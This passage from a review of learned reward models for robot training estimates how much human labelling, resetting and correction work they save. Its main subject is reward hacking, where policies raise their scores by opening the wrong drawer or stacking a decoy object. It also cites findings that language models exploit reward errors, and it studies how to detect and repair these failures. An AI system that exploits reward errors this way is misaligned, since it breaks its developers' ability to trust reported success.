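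The test was right in all nine of the study's comparisons, seven of which were predictions made before training. It took 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 in one training run. In simulation, the program can label the rollouts from the positions of the objects. On a physical robot, a person has to label them, which would take up to about an hour and a half at ten seconds per video. Robometer's scores for videos of the physical arm before training also showed a clear warning sign, since wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and successes only 0.34, with an overall average of 0.10.

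Choosing what to compare takes some understanding of the policy. With the target in the second position, wrong stacks averaged about 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all rollouts, so using the overall average as the baseline would have predicted an increase that didn't happen. The test also covers only the kinds of failure that someone has labelled. If a robot learned to bend the drawer's handle and nobody had defined that as a separate outcome, the test would not detect it.

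### Taking the wrong object out of the picture

When the test indicates a problem, the reward has to change. Luo and colleagues tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", but this ranked wrong-object failures above successes. They had more success editing the frames given to the reward model, Robometer. After each rollout, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and redraws the eight frames, which Robometer then scores.

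If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes only fell from 0.64 to 0.61. The test now predicted no increase in wrong-object failures, and training agreed:

| Task and measure | Original frames | Redrawn frames |
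|---|---|---|
| Drawer in simulation, change in success | +10.2 points | +14.1 points |
| Drawer in simulation, change in wrong-object failures | +10.9 points | +1.9 points |
| Drawer on a physical arm, wrong-object failures | 24.2% | 10.8% |
| Stacking with the decoy in the second position, wrong stacks | 69% | 0% |

Redrawing the frames without moving anything back didn't help, so the benefit came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 rollouts. In 85 of the original 88 successes, the policy had nudged another drawer at least that far.

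The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can put objects back and redraw the scene, and a list of the objects that the instruction names. A physical robot can benefit only if its policy trains in simulation first. The method works less well when the robot must move objects that the instruction doesn't name. "Clear the table" names none of the objects to be moved, and putting a plate in a cupboard may require moving a cup out of the way. Resetting objects also hides damage. If the robot knocks over a glass while opening the correct drawer, the redrawn frames show the glass standing up.

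These experiments cover two simulated tasks and one on a physical robot, all with the same type of policy. They are strong evidence that the problem exists and that the researchers understand its cause on these tasks, but they don't show how often it occurs elsewhere.

### Why accuracy can still predict learning

Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of policies trained on it, which may seem to contradict the drawer results. They trained policies on three simulated tasks, using the base model before any reward training and versions saved at different stages of that training. Policies did better with the reward models that had smaller average errors. Liang and colleagues similarly found, on two simulated tasks, that policies learned faster with reward models that ranked rollouts better.

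Both findings can hold because they concern different outcomes. Lee and colleagues measured task success, which Robometer also raised on the drawer task. A reward that increases both successes and wrong-object failures would appear effective in their experiment. Their correlation also compares good reward models with poor ones, and a better model can still be badly wrong about one kind of failure.

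An average error can hide such a mistake. Suppose a reward model gives 5 out of 5 to every wrong-object failure that deserves a 1, but scores everything else perfectly. With wrong-object failures in 14.1% of rollouts, its average error is 0.141 × 4, or 0.56, which is lower than the 0.665 of the best model on RoboRewardBench. Average error is therefore useful for choosing between reward models, but someone still has to check how the chosen model scores the failures that matter.

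### Other defences

One defence is to train a small classifier on outcomes of the specific task. Luo and colleagues fitted one to 384 labelled drawer rollouts, including some from policies that had trained on learned rewards. On the second layout, training on the classifier's output raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, while Robometer raised success by 8.4 points. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score did no better than the classifier alone. The simulator provided the labels, but on a physical robot a person would have to provide them for each new task.

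Training general reward models on more failures could also help. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) found that three leading robot reward models gave too much credit for unsafe, clumsy and superficially correct behaviour. Even a modest amount of real data on bad behaviour reduced these false positives. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer further on about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections, its ranking score on that kind of data rose from 0.44 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. For the drawer problem, the most relevant examples would show the same action on a different object in the same scene.

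A reward can also be withheld when the evidence is weak. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, use one successful demonstration as a measuring scale. Their network compares the robot's last few frames with short clips from the demonstration and finds the best match. Let $q_t$ be the position of that clip in the demonstration, from 0 to 1, $g_t$ the strength of the match and $\delta$ the minimum strength required for that clip. The progress $p_t$ is

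$$p_t = \begin{cases} q_t & \text{if } g_t \ge \delta \text{ and } q_t > p_{t-1} \\ p_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot receives a reward of 1 whenever $p_t$ rises and 0 otherwise. If the robot has reached 0.4 and its camera image weakly resembles the clip at 0.9, it receives no reward. A strong match at 0.5 gives it a reward of 1, but it gets nothing more for undoing and repeating that step.

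Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. With the minimum strength in place, the failure earned half as much reward as the success. Without it, the failure earned almost twice as much. They then trained a physical two-armed robot for 90 episodes per task with each of three rewards and ran 30 test trials:

| Task | Before training | Success or failure only | Robometer | RARM |
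|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Robometer did much worse than the sparse reward at passing an object between arms, so a dense reward can be worse than a sparse one if its estimates are unreliable. RARM did best on every task, but it needs a new demonstration for each one and has trouble with repeated steps that look alike. Its results don't show whether it would reject a confident match to the wrong drawer.

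An *ensemble* uses several reward models instead of one, so that disagreement among them can serve as a warning. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. If three models score a rollout 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7, the lowest is 0.3, and subtracting the variance once from the average gives 0.62.

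This works only if the models make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using different models, or the same model with different random starting points, doesn't guarantee different mistakes once a policy starts searching for errors. For example, Robometer and RoboReward are both based on Qwen3-VL, and both scored wrong-object failures well above their own overall averages. An ensemble of the two would show little disagreement, and even taking the lower score would reward opening the wrong drawer.

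Caution at the start of training can also backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models exploited errors in the reward more during later training if they were first trained in a way that kept them close to their original behaviour. Whether this happens with robots is unknown.

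## What human work is saved and what remains

Scoring rollouts is only one of the jobs that people do around a robot in training. Automatic rewards remove some of these jobs, move others to an earlier stage and leave the rest alone:

| Job | Effect of automatic rewards | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the reward | Mostly removed | Describe the task and, for many methods, write a success test for the simulator |
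| Judging rollouts during training | Removed for a new task | Supply the recordings, and some of the scores, that reward models learn from |
| Demonstrating | Moved earlier or left | Record data for the reward model and for the starting policy |
| Resetting the scene | Left | Put objects back after most rollouts on physical robots |
| Stepping in | Left | Stop dangerous movements, free stuck objects and sometimes correct the robot |
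| Checking the result | Left, and more important | Label rollouts before training and test the finished policy |

The entry for demonstrating is split because demonstrations can define the reward, as in Rank2Reward, or give the policy a first rough version of the skill. For a new task, a general reward model can replace the first kind of demonstration but not the second.

### Twenty-eight hours of judging

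The earlier estimate of 14 hours for the drawer study's 5,040 training rollouts assumed ten seconds each, which is long enough to see whether a drawer is open. Suppose a judge needs 20 seconds, because they also have to notice which object the robot touched and whether it knocked anything over:

$$5{,}040 \times 20\text{ s} = 28\text{ hours}, \qquad 512 \times 20\text{ s} \approx 2.8\text{ hours}$$

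Labelling 512 rollouts for the check that Luo and colleagues run before training takes about 3 hours. A reward model plus this check therefore saves about 25 of the 28 hours of human judging, or 90%. Labelling another 512 rollouts to test the finished policy would bring the total to 5.7 hours, about a fifth of the original 28.

The labels describe the rollouts, not the reward model, so the same 512 labels can be used to test any number of reward models. A new task or a different starting policy requires a new set.

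The computing cost is tiny by comparison, about a dollar at RoboJev's price. Methods that search for a reward program cost far more, because they replace an expert's time with many training runs.

Dense rewards don't fit this calculation because nobody would provide them by hand. Spending 20 seconds on each of the 75 decisions in every rollout would take a person 2,100 hours. An automatic dense reward therefore gives the robot information it would not otherwise have received.

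### One human judgement per rollout

Some of the strongest results on physical robots still use human judges. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained a policy at the robotics company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. A person marks each rollout as a success or a failure, and the reward follows from that mark:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

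$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict the remaining return from the camera images and the instruction. For a rollout on its way to success, the remaining return is minus the number of steps left.

The system then measures how much better a stretch of $N$ steps went than expected, which is its *advantage*:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

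Here $V(o_t)$ is the prediction from what the robot observes at step $t$. Suppose the prediction rises from −60 to −45 over ten steps. Each step counts as −1, so the advantage is −10 − 45 + 60 = 5. The robot made 15 steps' worth of progress in ten steps. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled by whether its advantage was above a threshold. When the policy runs, it receives the label for good actions.

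The value function turns one human judgement per rollout into a dense signal, much like the predictions of steps remaining that Ghasemipour and colleagues used. Unlike those predictions, the value function also learns from failures.

For T-shirts and shorts, the researchers ran two rounds of training with 300 rollouts each on four robots, without correcting the robots' movements. The robots then folded 50% more items per hour. Box assembly was harder, and each of its two rounds used 600 autonomous rollouts and 360 in which an expert could take over. The number of boxes assembled per hour doubled. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except folding the more varied laundry. The espresso policy ran for 13 hours straight.

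The two rounds of box assembly total 1,920 rollouts, which would take about 11 hours to judge at 20 seconds each. Watching the 720 rollouts with an expert at the controls would take 120 hours if each used the full ten minutes allowed. For a long task like this, an automatic judge would save much less human work than a policy that needed no corrections.

Amin and colleagues state that their system relies on people for labels, corrections and resets. Its training also began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.

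### Practising without a labeller

In *Find Something You Can't Do*, the FIND system replaces the human judge during training with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which compares images from before and after each attempt. In a test on 100 pairs of images, the model's judgments matched the human labels every time, and those of four other models matched on 95 to 98 pairs. With only 100 pairs tested, GPT-5.6 Terra's true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

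FIND also avoids most resets. Its eight tasks form four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer, or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. After each attempt, the model identifies which tasks are currently possible. The system then picks one at random, favouring those with low success over the last 20 attempts. If the robot succeeds at opening the drawer 90% of the time but at hanging the mug only 40% of the time, it practises hanging the mug six times as often when both are possible.

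In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts. Judging them at 20 seconds each would have taken a person two and a half hours. People still stepped in 30 times, usually because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. Sometimes objects had become hard to separate, and twice an object was out of reach.

The robot needed help in only 6.6% of attempts, but that averages once every 12 minutes, and the longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, so somebody had to stay nearby. That person could also press a button to mark each attempt as a success or failure, so the automatic judge saves much less of their time than its accuracy suggests. It would save more if one person looked after many robots.

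Before practice, people also recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, 400 in all, to train the starting policy. To measure progress, they scored 20 rollouts per task at each checkpoint, which is 160 rollouts per checkpoint for one training run and 800 across all five runs. Someone who only wanted a working robot could test less but would still need to test some, because the judge's mistakes don't show up in the success rate it reports.

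Models differ in speed as well as accuracy. GPT-5.6 Terra took an average of 2.6 seconds to judge an attempt and 4.1 seconds to choose the next task, or about 51 minutes over 456 attempts. Kimi K3 was nearly as accurate but took 16.9 and 33.5 seconds, so the same decisions would take 6.4 hours, which is longer than the run itself.

### Ninety-six robots and their operators

By contrast, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, keeps human labels and resets but does without new demonstrations or corrections. The approach, Collective Experience Learning, lets up to 96 two-armed robots share one policy and pool their rollouts.

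The policy learns by imitating the fleet's own successes. Failures determine which parts of those successes it practises most:

1. An operator marks a rollout as a failure.
2. The program takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end.
3. It searches the successful rollouts for the ten stretches that look most similar, comparing both camera images and joint positions.
4. The policy trains more often on the actions in and around those stretches.

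If a robot often drops a phone charger while passing it between its hands, the policy trains on more examples of robots passing the charger successfully. This requires only a label of success or failure, not a reward model or value function.

The researchers trained a separate policy for each of five tasks, for about seven to eight hours each. They tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had contributed no training data:

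| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plug in a charger and put a phone in place | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Screw a stool together | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Pack a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The flower result is a gain of one success in 120, but the other gains are large. On the same five tasks, people steering the robots by remote control succeeded about 81% of the time, so the policies were more reliable than the people who taught them.

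In the run with 96 robots, the fleet completed 9,834 rollouts in just under seven hours, not counting a lunch break. At 20 seconds each, judging them by hand would take 55 hours, or the full attention of eight people throughout the run. The paper doesn't report the operators' hours, and the same people also reset the scenes, so labelling may have added less work than this. Even so, an automatic judge would save far more work for this fleet than for a single robot.

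Resets probably take more time than labeling. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were moving. The others were idle for a total of about 210 robot-hours, or 78 seconds per rollout. Faults account for only 8.3 of those hours. The robots presumably spent most of the rest waiting for someone to reset the scene or label the result. Even if a judge labeled each result in three seconds, someone would still have to reset the scene, for example by taking the phone out of its box.

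The results in the "before" column also depend on a great deal of human work. Averaged over the five tasks, policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded 36.3% of the time. Training on corrections, with people taking over when a robot went wrong, raised this to 81.0%. Autonomous practice, without corrections, then raised it to 97.3%. The human corrections added almost three times as many percentage points as the autonomous practice, although the last points are often the hardest to gain.

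For packing the phone, the correction stage produced 978 successful recordings of two and a half minutes each. People were in control for 58% of the frames, or about 24 hours of steering. The fleet also used 48 graphics processors to run and train the policy.

### Testing the bottleneck claim

These projects can test whether rewards are *the* bottleneck because, in two of them, human operators supplied the reward. Their judgements are about as good a reward signal as physical robots get.

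In the phone-packing task, training with 96 robots gave a success rate of 98.3%, compared with 86.7% for 16 robots. With eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it started, although the quality of the labels was presumably the same for every fleet size. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a larger fleet provided more rollouts and probably more variety.

How the policy used its experience also mattered. When the 16-robot version trained on all successful actions equally instead of concentrating on those that resembled its failures, success fell by 22.5 percentage points, from 86.7% to 64.2%, with the same kind of labels. In the study by Lee and colleagues, replacing a person's judgements with RoboReward's lowered success by 10 points on one physical task and 25 on another. The comparison is rough because the robots and tasks differ, but the reward doesn't appear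 to be the only thing that limits learning.

The researchers also tried a version of Amin and colleagues' method on phone packing, and it reached only 75.0%. This is weak evidence against that method, because they ran a single round with 458 new recordings, while the 96 robots collected almost 10,000. The result fits the view that the amount of practice itself limits performance.

Exploration, which means finding actions worth rewarding, may also still require human work. FIND's designers assume that the starting policy already has some ability on every task. Amin and colleagues say their exploration relies on randomness in the policy and on human corrections. Neither project shows a physical robot learning a skill from scratch.

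Reward and exploration are hard to separate, because each can make up for the other. A good dense reward can lead an untrained policy to its first success, as RoboStep's did in simulation, but fifty demonstrations can do the same without a dense reward. The reward therefore matters most when a robot starts from scratch, and less when it has demonstrations or already succeeds on half its attempts.

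Resets also limit practice. FIND needed few because its tasks undo each other, but many useful tasks have no other task that reverses them. A robot can practise opening and closing an egg carton all day, but one that cracks eggs needs a person to bring more. The FIND paper acknowledges this limit and adds that restoring a scene can be harder than the original task, so a robot that could always reset its own workspace might already have most of the skills it was supposed to learn.

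### The case for moving practice into simulation

A simulator removes that problem because it can restore any scene instantly. Vedder's argument in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* about where robot learning should go centres on this ability.

Vedder bases his argument on the history of language models, which first learned by imitating text and were fluent but often confidently wrong. Reinforcement learning then made them more reliable by scoring their final answers, and it now uses most of the computing in their training. Vedder expects robots to follow the same path. Models that imitate people already perform basic tasks, and he says GPT-6 Astra can control robots on some of these tasks without further training. But imitation leaves the models unreliable, and he calls it "prima facie untenable" for people to correct a robot on every new task.

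He proposes building simulations of real scenes, training a policy in them with reinforcement learning, and transferring it back to the physical robot. He has "a high degree of confidence" that this approach will win.

The fleet results support his diagnosis. Most of the improvement came from corrections, which people had to provide separately for each of the five tasks. A simulator would also eliminate the 210 robot-hours of waiting. The results give less support to his remedy, since the fleet reached 93% to 99% success with physical practice. Amin and colleagues also improved T-shirt folding over two rounds without corrections.

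Simulation doesn't remove the need to define a reward, either. Mathematical problems often come with an answer that a program can check. A simulated kitchen provides exact positions, but even with Eureka and similar methods, a person still has to decide which positions count as a tidy shelf. An exact reward may also not be enough, as the drawer study showed. Building a simulation that matches each new scene closely enough takes work too, especially for cloth, liquids and soft objects.

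### An agent that writes the robot's program

A robot may not need a reward function if an agent can write its control program directly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* with a system called RAX. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, receives an instruction, camera images, depth measurements and access to the robot's controls. It tries the task, looks at what happened and rewrites its code. RAX doesn't update any network's parameters, and the finished program runs without the agent.

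On a physical robot arm, RAX learned to open an air fryer's drawer, put a banana inside and close the drawer. The agent built a geometric model of the fryer from depth measurements and found that the 18-centimetre banana would fit the 19-centimetre basket only if the hand tilted. Its first success took 72 minutes of computation and 3 minutes of movement, and used 262,000 tokens. The finished program needed 18 seconds of computation and 2.5 minutes of movement. RAX learned five tabletop tasks on this arm and a long tidying task on a mobile robot, all without demonstrations.

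The larger tests were in simulation. On DexJoCo, a set of 11 tasks for robot arms with human-like hands, the average success rate depended strongly on how many practice attempts the agent had:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| RAX, 2 attempts per task | 31.9% |
| RAX, 8 attempts | 86.9% |
| RAX, 32 attempts | 96.7% |
| Best earlier policy | 65.3% |

More practice didn't help on every task. On one task involving glasses, success was 100% after 8 attempts, 55% after 16 and 93% after 32. Each figure comes from a single program, and some programs are worse than others.

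RAX also did better on a benchmark that moves objects to new places. Its programs succeeded 76.0% of the time without practising on the new layouts and 84.4% after up to five further attempts, compared with 42.3% for the best policy trained on demonstrations. The programs measure where an object, such as a bowl, is, so they don't depend on its usual position.

These results are strong evidence that a robot can gain a broad set of skills before anyone solves reward design. RAX avoids dense rewards because the agent can work out what went wrong from an error message or a picture. The agent still has to know whether it succeeded. On the physical robots, it judged this itself. In the seven simulated tasks used to study the effect of more practice, it received the benchmark's scoring rules and an image of the finished task, so people had already defined success.

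Some human work remains. On the physical robots, an operator reset the scene between attempts and had to enable the robot's motors before it could move. During practice, the mobile robot pushed a cabinet while turning, and the arm drove its elbow into a camera. The agent turned both accidents into rules for its later programs. When the mobile robot overloaded its wrist by lifting a bucket from a squat, the operator told it to stand up first.

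Without depth measurements, RAX's average score on three simulated tasks fell from 31.1 to 13.8 out of 100. Demonstrations also helped walking robots. With three recordings per task, RAX succeeded in 89.8% of tests on a simulated humanoid. When the researchers removed the recorded movements and kept only the robot's observations, success fell to 81.9%, even with more practice. The robot has to explore to discover how to walk, and a better way of judging success wouldn't solve that problem.

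### Reasons to keep asking people

Human feedback takes work, but it also determines what the robot should try to do. A video of someone folding a shirt, for example, doesn't show whether the owner cares about the collar. In one of Amin and colleagues' experiments, a shirt counted as properly folded only if the collar was centred and faced up. The existing policy often failed this stricter test. After two rounds of 600 rollouts, with new labels but no new demonstrations or corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

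The tests in *Learning from Fleet Experience* had similar rules. An attempt at arranging flowers counted as a failure if the robot moved the vase by more than 2 centimetres or made no progress for more than eight seconds. A judge that sees only before-and-after images can't detect such a pause, and a person would have to specify for any judge that pauses matter.

A single verdict can also hide disagreement about what matters. Suppose one rollout opens a drawer in five seconds and bangs it against its stop, while another opens it gently in 15 seconds. If the judges split evenly, the usual formula for learning from comparisons gives both rollouts the same return. The robot then learns nothing from them about speed or care, even though the judges may all agree on which rollout was faster and which was gentler.

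In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let annotators name the qualities they care about in ordinary language, such as speed, safety or careful placement, and compare two rollouts on each one separately. A reward model takes a rollout and the name of a quality, and learns to give a reward for that quality. The policy then trains on these rewards, with the desired levels as an input. On four physical and two simulated multi-step tasks, this improved results by 38 percentage points over methods that used sparse rewards or a single overall preference.

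That large gain came from asking people for *more* feedback, on the kind of long task where a single success-or-failure label gives the least information about what went wrong. It supports asking more specific questions, but not necessarily having people answer all of them. A vision-language model could probably identify which rollout was faster, and perhaps which was gentler. A person would still have to decide how much extra time the robot should take to move a drawer quietly.
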